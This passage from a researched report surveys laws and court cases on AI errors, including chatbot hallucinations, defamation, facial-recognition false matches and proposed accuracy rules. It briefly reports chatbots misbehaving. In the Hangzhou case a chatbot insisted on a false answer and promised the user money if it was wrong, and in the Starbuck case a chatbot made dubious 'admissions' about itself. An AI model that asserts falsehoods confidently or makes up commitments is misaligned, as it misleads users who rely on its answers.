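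**State law.** From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require many businesses to give notice when they use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. People will be able to ask how the technology reached a decision and, with some exceptions, to opt out. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business falls outside them only if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This describes good review better than most laws do, but the regulations do not set a minimum accuracy for the technology.

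Colorado passed the first broad state law on using AI to make decisions about people in 2024, but postponed its start from February to June 2026 while legislators argued over its contents. Many summaries describe the original version, so anyone making such decisions in Colorado should work from the current text. In December 2025, a federal executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, so businesses must comply with them unless a court or Congress intervenes.

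### The duties side by side

| Duty | Error covered | Who must act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15: appropriate, declared accuracy | Wrong outputs of high-risk systems | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| AI Act, Article 10: suitable data | False patterns and bias that come from the data | Provider | As for Article 15 |
| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Errors that a reviewer could catch | Provider designs it; deployer supplies the reviewers | As for Article 15 |
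| AI Act, Article 5: ban on some crime prediction | Predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Provider and deployer | 2 February 2025 |
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 16: accuracy and correction | False personal data, including in chatbot answers | Controller | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22: limits on automated decisions | Any error in a serious decision made without real human involvement | Controller | 25 May 2018 |
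| China, Interim Measures | Inaccurate or unreliable generated content | Provider of a public service | 15 August 2023 |
| US federal purchasing order | Untruthful or overconfident answers from language models | Agencies, through contracts with vendors | July 2025; agency policies due March 2026 |
| US medical device law | Unsafe or ineffective devices, including software | Manufacturer | In force |
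| US health-record rule | Undisclosed limits of predictive tools | Developer of certified software | 1 January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 |
| US Rule 707 (proposed) | Unreliable machine output offered as evidence | Party that offers it | December 2027 at the earliest |
| California privacy regulations | Errors in significant decisions without real human involvement | Business that uses the system | 1 January 2027 |

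## What regulators and courts have done about errors

The AI Act's accuracy duties have not yet taken effect, so courts and regulators have dealt with AI errors mainly under older laws on consumer protection, personal data, defamation and negligence. Many of the cases ended in settlements or are still at an early stage, so they are better evidence of which arguments have worked so far than of what the law will finally require.

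### Missing warnings and flattering figures

In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, announced that it had closed investigations into the chatbot providers DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and the Turkish company behind Nova AI. It suspected that they had not warned users clearly enough about hallucinations. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek had shown only a general notice, with no Italian translation, that its answers came from AI and were "for reference only". The authority thought this could be an unfair commercial practice, because people who don't know that some of a service's answers are made up cannot decide sensibly whether to rely on it for medical or legal questions.

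The companies offered changes, and the authority made them binding without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. All three must now display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window. DeepSeek must show another when a user asks about law, medicine or money. Nova AI must also explain that it only passes questions to other companies' chatbots. A company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

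DeepSeek told the authority that nobody has found a way to eliminate hallucinations, but it promised to invest in reducing them. It plans to filter training data more carefully, train the model further on specialised questions and answers, and have it consult reputable sources as it answers. These are standard methods, and GALA's account includes no target error rate, so the authority would struggle to prove that DeepSeek had done too little. The authority can check the warnings quickly, but the experiments on disclaimers give little reason to expect warnings to change what users believe.

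Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals, in breach of the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces maintained that the figure was accurate, and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed either to explain how it defines and calculates any such rate it advertises, or to have an independent auditor confirm the rate.

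A rate that low is very hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. A hospital that sees such a claim should ask how many summaries the vendor checked and what it counted as "severe".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought a similar case against Workado in 2025. The company had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been trained mainly on academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text, little better than guessing. Workado agreed not to advertise an accuracy figure without reliable evidence. Regulators can therefore use rules against false advertising to address false patterns when a company quotes a tool's accuracy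 on one kind of case to customers who will use it on another.

### Wrong answers to customers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay the difference.

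Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one page of a website was more reliable than another. In February 2024 it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. It also did not depend on how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model.

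A court in China reached the opposite result on a similar complaint. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. It admitted the error only after he supplied information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

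The court first held that the promise was not binding. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that an AI system cannot make a commitment because it is not a legal person. The company had not used the chatbot to make such an offer, and a user could not reasonably interpret a randomly generated sentence as one.

The court then had to decide whether the claim required fault. Under Chinese law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while a company that provides a service is normally liable only if it was careless. Zhejiang Legal Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) lists four reasons for treating the chatbot as a service:

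- It has no single, specific use, and there is no workable quality standard for inspecting its output.
- The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in itself.
- The provider can neither foresee nor control each answer well enough.
- Liability without fault could burden providers unduly and hold back the industry.

The man had to show a breach of duty because he complained of lost time and opportunity, not an injury to his body, property or reputation. The court said a provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the technical methods common in the industry to make answers more reliable. It does not have to guarantee that each answer is accurate. The court found no fault because this provider had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat, and it used retrieval.

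The claim would have failed anyway. The man had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or spent extra money, and the court found that the false answer had not influenced his decisions.

The third duty is fairly weak, because a provider can meet it by doing what its competitors do, even if they all do too little. An American federal appeals court recognised this problem in 1932, when it held that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. The case concerned tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. The Hangzhou court does expect more of services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship. CTILS notes that the ruling does not settle what a provider owes to a vulnerable user who comes to real harm.

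Accounts of the case disagree about when the court ruled. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, puts the ruling in January 2026. But CTILS cites a notice, published by the court on 29 December 2025, that the judgment had already taken effect. Parties to a Chinese civil case normally have 15 days to appeal, and neither side appealed, so the court must have ruled by about the middle of December. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* also fits this date, because it places the dismissal "last month".

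The Canadian and Chinese cases differ mostly in their facts. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own rules, which the airline could easily have checked, and the customer lost money. The Chinese provider's chatbot took questions on every subject, and its user could not prove any loss. An organization that puts a chatbot on its own website should expect to be in Air Canada's position.

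### False statements about people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that it told him he had murdered two of his sons and been jailed for 21 years. The false story included true details of his life. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle (noyb, 2025). The group wants the authority to fine OpenAI and, according to Dawn, to order it to delete the output and adjust its model.

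ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI updated it to search the internet when someone asks about a person. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Holmen and noyb still worry that the false information is in the model. More than 20 months after noyb filed the complaint, there seems to be no public decision. One obstacle is that OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider for European users, which would normally make Ireland's regulator responsible. An earlier noyb complaint about ChatGPT, filed in Austria, ended up in Ireland for this reason. In the Norwegian case, noyb named the American company instead, arguing that it makes the decisions.

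Defamation suits are another route, but American law makes them hard to win. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This test fits newspapers, where an editor reads a story before it appears, better than AI companies, where no one reads an answer before the user does.

In the first American case to reach a judgment, Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon realised the accusation was false and never published it. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the obvious mistakes in the conversation. The judge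 also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or malicious, or that he had suffered any loss.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because AI-generated search results had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. According to PPC Land, customers who cancelled their contracts told the company that they had read about the supposed lawsuit on Google. Wolf River can therefore point to readers who believed the statement and to money it lost, neither of which Walters could do. There seems to be no judgment on its claim yet.

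Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first complained to Google about its chatbot in 2023, and the company's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October that year, including false accusations of rape and a false claim that he had been convicted of assault. In July 2026 the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). The judge reasoned that if the letters identified the false statements and reached the people responsible, and those people then did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice.

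At this stage Judge Adams had to decide only whether Starbuck could possibly succeed, an easy test to meet in Delaware. Starbuck relies partly on the chatbot's "admissions" that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams accepted that these might be true, since nobody had yet examined the system. But a chatbot cannot normally access logs of other people's conversations, so the precise number may well be another hallucination. Google also argued that its disclaimers defeated the claim. Adams postponed that question because the court had no evidence of which users had seen which warnings.

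In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois also let part of James Keene's defamation suit against Google proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google's search summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The AI may have confused him with a serial killer he helped the FBI investigate. Keene has since added to the suit statements from 2026 that he says appeared long after he told Google about the mistake.

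### The Munich ruling on search summaries

A German court has gone further. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI summary above the results began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions. It had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies. The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced much the same text.

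On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court, ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it was only showing what other websites contained. European law gives search engines and hosts some protection when they pass on other people's content. But the court found that the statements were Google's own, because the summary had its own wording and structure and connected the publisher to companies that none of the linked pages connected it to.

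Google also argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court answered that a false statement does not usually become lawful just because a reader could disprove it with more research. It added that a summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link behind it. The court also pointed out that the publisher would have had little protection without a claim against Google, because it could not sue the websites for false statements they had never made.

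The order did not require proof of fault, since German law lets a victim stop an unlawful statement even if the person making it was careful. Damages would normally require fault. The court also left open whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only once someone complains, because these companies had complained twice. Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

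The ruling does not make Google liable for every poor summary. PPC Land describes a 2025 case in which plastic surgeons objected to a summary about a medical procedure. A court in Frankfurt refused to ban the summary because it was not false when read as a whole, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false one. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, concludes from the Munich judgment and a second German decision that a provider is in principle liable for AI output as if it had written it, if readers understand the output as the provider's own statement.

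### Scores and matches

Regulators have brought most of the notable cases about predictive systems, because the people affected often don't know that one was used on them. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search her, or tell her to leave. The FTC alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches, more often in shops in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

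Some of the errors were obvious from the company's own records. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one suspect in more than 130 shops, from New York to Seattle. To trigger them all, that person would have had to visit at least 26 shops a day across the country.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable precautions, a charge that did not require proof that the company meant any harm. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, kept out poor-quality photographs, trained staff properly or tracked false matches. One supplier had expressly refused in its contract to guarantee that its product was accurate. The disclaimer protected the supplier against Rite Aid, but it was also a clear sign that Rite Aid should do its own testing. In December 2023 the company agreed not to use facial recognition for security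 for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. It paid no fine and denied the allegations.

In a more recent case, the student loan company Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over a lending model. The state's attorney general alleged that the model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested the model for such effects. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. The default rates may have predicted losses accurately, like the postcode in the earlier example, in which case an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

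The EU's highest court has made credit scores somewhat easier to challenge. An Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check had rated her credit too poor. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the company that ran the check had used and how, in terms she could understand rather than as a complex formula. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

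### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, many people injured by faulty software in the EU will no longer have to prove that anyone was careless. A new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale or into use after that date. A substantial change to an older system, for instance through an update, can also bring it under the new rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

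A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it continues to learn after release. A warning cannot by itself make an unsafe product safe.

A patient could rarely prove such a defect without seeing how the software works. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if

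- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. The AI Act's accuracy requirements could support the second presumption in the list, but not while they are postponed.

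The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and companies cannot claim. A patient whose sepsis an alarm missed might have a case, but someone wrongly refused a loan would not. Most people falsely accused of fraud, as in the MiDAS and Dutch tax authority cases, would also have no claim unless the accusation had made them ill. Holmen would need a diagnosed psychological injury, since the directive does not cover damage to reputation.

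It is also unclear how the directive applies to a chatbot's false answer, because its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court rejected a product liability claim over a newspaper's health tip. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. A chatbot's provider could argue that dangerous dietary advice is likewise information, not a product. The injured user could reply that a newspaper merely carries its text, whereas the software's function is to produce answers, so an answer that poisons people is a malfunction. The user's argument seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

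### Warnings, fault and finding out

The outcomes differ on whether a warning protects the provider, whether the victim must show fault, and how anyone learned of the error.

| Case or law | Did a warning protect the company? | Was fault needed? | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | No | Yes; the tribunal found carelessness | Air Canada refused the refund |
| Hangzhou | Yes, together with technical measures | Yes; the court found none | The user checked the university's website |
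| Walters | Yes | Yes; he could not show any | A journalist recognised the answer as false |
| Starbuck | Undecided | Yes, actual malice | People asked him about the claims, among other ways |
| Munich | No | No, for an order to stop | Someone searched for the company's name |
| Rite Aid | Not tested | Yes, a lack of reasonable precautions | Regulators investigated |
| Product Liability Directive | Not by itself | No | A court can order disclosure |

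Warnings have helped providers most when the complaint comes from the person who received the answer, or when the claim depends on whether that person believed it. They are a weak defence against a complaint from someone like Holmen, who is harmed by what other people read about him. A warning may make readers more doubtful, but it doesn't correct the false statement, and he never agreed to take the risk. Italy's cases also show that a provider can face action for leaving out a warning. Providers should therefore display one, but not rely on it as a defence.

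Where the law requires fault, a written complaint can matter more than anything about the model. Before Starbuck wrote to Google, the company could say it did not know what its chatbot was saying about him, but that was much harder to argue afterwards. A victim should therefore save a dated copy of the answer, name the exact false statements and send them to the provider's legal department. A provider needs a working complaints channel, since the Munich court held it against Google that the company had not checked the summary even after two complaints.

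The hardest part for victims is finding out that a system made a mistake about them. Wolf River learned of the false claim about a lawsuit because customers explained why they had cancelled, but customers who chose another company from the start would have had no reason to get in touch. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about its facial recognition and told staff not to reveal it, so a woman followed around the shop by a guard could not have known that a false match was the reason. The right to an explanation and the directive's disclosure rules help only people who already suspect a mistake. For the others, the best hope is a regulator that can demand a company's records without waiting for a complaint.

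## Which further rules have been proposed

Current law leaves two large gaps. Few accuracy requirements cover general chatbots, and people harmed by a wrong score often never find out about it. Xu (2026) concludes in *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle* that neither the EU nor China has a rule aimed specifically at hallucinations. Lawmakers who want to go further can choose from several proposals, each of which suits some errors much better than others.

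### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a legal duty on providers of language models to reduce what they call "careless speech". They worry less about obvious inventions than about small errors in confident answers, which only an expert would notice. An answer counts as careless speech if it responds to a question of fact, a reasonable user would take it as true, and it has at least one of these faults:

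- It contains a false or invented statement.
- It reflects one school of thought where several exist.
- It leaves out context that the reader needs.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty.
- It cites no sources, or misrepresents the ones it cites.

The harm builds up slowly. A student who learns a slightly wrong account of a famine suffers no loss a court could measure. But if millions of people read the same account, and developers train later models on text that repeats it, better accounts may become harder to find. Wachter and colleagues looked for existing duties of truth in EU law and found them mainly in particular fields, such as science, education and archives. These duties rarely bind private companies.

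Under the proposal, providers would have to align their models with reliable and varied sources, report publicly how they do so, and involve the public when a subject is contested. The University of Oxford (2024) adds practical measures, including openness about training data and building fact-checking and confidence scores into answers. The duty is meant to address hallucinations in general chatbots and would do little about a wrong fraud score.

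The argument for it is that current governance, according to Wachter, encourages companies to limit their liability and maximise profit "rather than making the technology more truthful". A 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice is a partial precedent. The court ruled against Google because its autocomplete function had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after a businessman's name. Google had calculated the suggestions from other people's searches, but the court held that users still expect them to have some real connection with the person. The ruling only weakly supports a general duty, as Wachter and colleagues partly concede, because the case concerned a man's reputation and Google had to act only once it knew of the problem.

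Free speech is the most serious objection. A government that can punish false answers must decide which answers are false, and it might use that power during an election or a war. China's rules include both a duty of accuracy and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". In 2012, the US Supreme Court held that the constitution protects some deliberate lies, in the case of a man who falsely claimed to hold a military medal. Whether it also protects a chatbot's answers is unsettled. Many questions, such as what caused the First World War, also have no agreed answer.

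Wachter and colleagues reply that nobody, public or private, should be the sole judge of truth. Under the procedural duty they propose, a regulator would check whether the provider tests its model, shows its sources and reveals disagreement between historians, without ruling on the causes of the war. This answers much of the objection but makes the duty hard to enforce. They accept that reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer is careless, and almost any short answer leaves out context. A lawmaker could more safely require the parts an inspector can check, such as accuracy tests and citations that support the text.

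### A burden to justify predicting

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) propose in *Against Predictive Optimization* that developers and deployers should have to justify "predictive optimization" before using it. They use the term for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college might predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predicted grades. Setting a minimum test score or training a model to imitate past admissions decisions would not count.

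Wang and colleagues consider such systems "illegitimate by default". At present, campaigners and journalists have to prove that a system does harm. Under the proposal, its developer and deployer would have to answer 27 questions about seven shortcomings:

| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so tutoring would not keep her |
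| The model predicts a substitute for what matters | A court wants to know about future crimes, but the data record arrests |
| The training data do not match the cases in use | In some places that use an American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| People's lives are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial crime-risk score with access to 137 |
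| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS had different false positive rates for different racial groups |
| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | Defendants cannot correct wrong criminal records used by COMPAS |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed early |

Better engineering often cannot equalise the error rates between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 will reoffend in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, a score flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 400 people, 160 of them wrongly, which is 27% of the 600 who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 800 who would not have reoffended. A flag is equally reliable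 in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are nearly three times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

To test their argument on real systems, Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 uses of predictive optimization. They selected eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, Allegheny County's child-protection score, and tools for hiring, lending and life insurance. They looked for each of the seven shortcomings in each system and found some evidence in all 56 combinations.

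In 34 of the 56, however, including all seven entries for the life insurance tool, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues blame this largely on developers' secrecy, which is a fair reason to make developers produce the evidence. But the exercise does not show how often the shortcomings outweigh the benefits. It also has no comparison group, and a similar search of decisions by loan officers and judges would probably find many of the same faults.

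Decisions may be worse when made without a score than with one. Wang and colleagues themselves call human judgment noisy, costly and biased. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when social workers could see a score. A strict burden of proof might have prevented that trial, although lawmakers could exempt supervised trials.

Wang and colleagues reply that, instead of a complex model or an official's hunch, an office could use a simple published formula, broad categories such as age, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harm. They would also demand more of a court that detains people than of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday. All four people who wrote that paper also contributed to *Bridging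 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which takes up the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it.

The burden makes the most sense for public bodies that use predictions to punish people or take something away from them, because those people cannot go elsewhere. Deployers should have to justify the consequences of being flagged as well as the model. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare scandal as a failure of an automated system, but a deployer could have justified the model without anyone questioning the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

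### Published error rates and ceilings

A more modest rule would make companies publish how often their systems are wrong. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point to a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to report each year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation. A stricter law could ban any system whose rate of wrong answers exceeds a set limit, such as 5%.

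A chatbot's measured error rate depends heavily on the test questions. Suppose it gets 1% of easy questions and 20% of medical questions wrong. If 80% of the test questions are easy and the other 20% are medical, its overall error rate is 0.8% + 4% = 4.8%, so it passes despite getting one in five medical questions wrong. The provider could also get below the ceiling by making the chatbot decline more questions.

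For a fraud detector, the meaning of 5% depends on what the errors are a share of. Take the earlier agency with 100,000 claims, whose detector catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds:

| The ceiling is 5% of | Honest claimants it may flag |
|---|---|
| All claims, counting the 100 missed frauds as errors | 4,900 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 |
| Flagged claims | 47 |

The strictest version allows about a hundredth as many false accusations as the others. Under the first version, a detector that never flagged anyone would easily pass, with an error rate of 1%. Errors also have different consequences, because a claimant can't ignore a stopped payment the way a chatbot's user can ignore a doubtful answer. Wang and colleagues note that most uses of prediction have no agreed standard for acceptable accuracy or for weighing false alarms against missed cases.

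A legal limit on error rates can still work for a narrow error that is easy to check. A legal research tool can look up every case it cites, so a law could reasonably demand that almost none be invented. For most other systems, publishing the counts is more useful. A chatbot's developer would report right answers, wrong answers and refusals by subject. A detector's developer would report how many cases it flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, missed, and correctly left unflagged. Buyers could then apply their own limits. Companies might still choose tests that make their systems look good, so the law would have to specify the test or let a regulator do so.

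### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the main aim of regulation. They support more accurate models but describe an "accuracy paradox" in which people trust a model more and check it less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining errors do more damage. They add that an accuracy test misses answers that mislead without being false.

The studies they cite for the paradox cannot show that accuracy causes misplaced trust, because none compared a more accurate model with a less accurate one. In one experiment, the tone of an AI's explanation changed people's decisions. In another, GPT-4 often persuaded people better than human opponents did when it could tailor its arguments to them. A third study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote with a language model's help, and a fourth compared stories by 293 writers and found that those written with AI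 were more alike.

In a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, office workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But people can be confident in a bad model, and a survey of this kind cannot show whether confidence reduces critical thinking or the other way round.

The paradox is still plausible, and the earlier arithmetic about reviewers gives a general test of when it matters. If a share e of answers is wrong and users catch a share c of the errors, e(1 − c) get through. Suppose a better model has an error rate of e′. Even if users stop checking altogether, fewer errors get through as long as

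e′ < e(1 − c)

If 10% of answers are wrong and users catch 60% of the errors, 4% get through. A new model with an error rate below 4% is therefore an improvement even if nobody checks it, while one with an error rate of 6% might not be. If users catch only 20% of the errors now, any rate below 8% is enough. The paradox is a risk mainly when a small improvement leads people to abandon careful checking. (The formula counts errors and ignores how serious they are.)

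Li and colleagues make a stronger case about misleading answers. They mention a user who said that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer said that the recommendation was a hallucination and that the company did not run advertisements. The product's name, price and link could all be correct in such an answer, so counting false statements would not reveal the problem.

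This is a reason to keep the accuracy rules and add others. EU consumer law, for instance, already forbids traders to mislead customers by leaving out important information. Li and colleagues suggest that models should express uncertainty and present several viewpoints, and that regulators should audit how diverse the models' answers are. Testers can check how well a model expresses uncertainty by measuring its calibration. Diversity is much harder to judge, and somebody would have to decide which viewpoints should be included.

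### Approval before sale

Lawmakers could require a regulator to approve AI systems before they are sold, as with new medicines. Prior approval suits predictive systems with one defined purpose, such as a sepsis alarm, and has the advantage of finding errors before they hurt anyone. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, most providers of listed high-risk systems will assess themselves.

Xu explains that China already requires providers of AI services with significant public influence to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities before launch. The assessment focuses on whether a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. According to Xu, controls like these serve political order more than the reliability of answers. The usefulness of approval therefore depends on what the assessment tests.

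Epic's revised sepsis alarm performed differently across hospitals, so a hospital could not have predicted its own results from a national approval. Providers also update their models, and if every update needs a new approval, some will leave known faults unfixed. A regulator can partly address these problems by approving a plan for future changes in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices, and by requiring each hospital to test the system on its own patients. A general chatbot is a poor candidate for approval because nobody can list all its uses. Approving it for one use, such as advising on drug doses, would be more practical.

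### Independent audit

Audits take place while a system is in use and do not depend on a victim's complaint. Michigan's review of its own fraud findings shows how valuable that can be. Audits could also help with chatbots, because an auditor inside the company could measure errors in real conversations, with users' names removed.

Li and colleagues describe three American bills, the Algorithmic Accountability Acts of 2019, 2022 and 2023, that would have required impact assessments and audits of high-risk systems. None became law. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a narrower law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their tools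 are covered.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor instead and charge the company. The law should give the auditor access to individual cases and their outcomes, including cases the system did not flag, because a summary written by the company may hide important errors. Reviewing cases costs money and exposes personal data, so random samples are better than full reviews for most systems.

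### Strict liability with insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed a directive that still required fault, and withdrew it in 2025. Lawmakers could extend strict liability to the harms that the EU's new product liability rules leave out, such as purely financial loss and damage to reputation.

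This proposal is attractive because no official has to decide how accurate a system should be. A company that pays for its errors has a reason to prevent them whenever prevention is cheaper. It cannot defend itself by pointing out that its competitors are equally careless. Insurance ensures that victims get paid, and insurers can charge more for riskier products.

Strict liability depends on victims making claims. Suppose a product causes 10,000 errors a year that cost people €200 each, €2 million in total. A safeguard costing €500,000 a year would halve the errors and save people €1 million. If every victim claims, the company will buy the safeguard. If only one in ten does, the safeguard saves the company just €100,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. Strict liability therefore works best when people know what happened to them, as Air Canada's customer did. It would do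 little for someone who never learns why a bank refused them a loan, and even less about the slow harms of careless speech, which have no identifiable victim.

The Hangzhou court refused to apply strict liability to a chatbot on different grounds, reasoning that providers cannot foresee every answer and that the cost could hold back the industry. Foresight matters less than it seems, since insurers routinely price accidents that nobody can predict individually. The cost is a real concern for a free chatbot that answers questions on every subject. Legislators could cap the damages or limit strict liability to products sold for a particular purpose. They could also combine strict liability with audits and make companies notify anyone auditors find they have harmed.

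### The case for restraint

One argument against most of these rules is that general law already covers the harms. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made the best-known version in 1996, about the internet. He compared a special law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse", noting that courts use ordinary law to settle disputes over horse sales, injuries and prizes. The record on AI gives this argument some support, since courts and regulators have used older laws against Air Canada's chatbot, Google's search summaries and Rite Aid's facial recognition. But these cases began only after somebody noticed a problem, and a remedy can take years. Michigan's claimants were still fighting for the right to sue nine years after the false accusations began.

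Falling error rates are another reason to wait. Charlotin credits better models and tools for much of the recent fall in recorded court cases, and scores on AA-Omniscience have risen. Rules can also become outdated quickly. In their 2024 paper on careless speech, Wachter and colleagues noted that many models could not base their references on actual documents. Chatbots with web search now do this routinely, though imperfectly.

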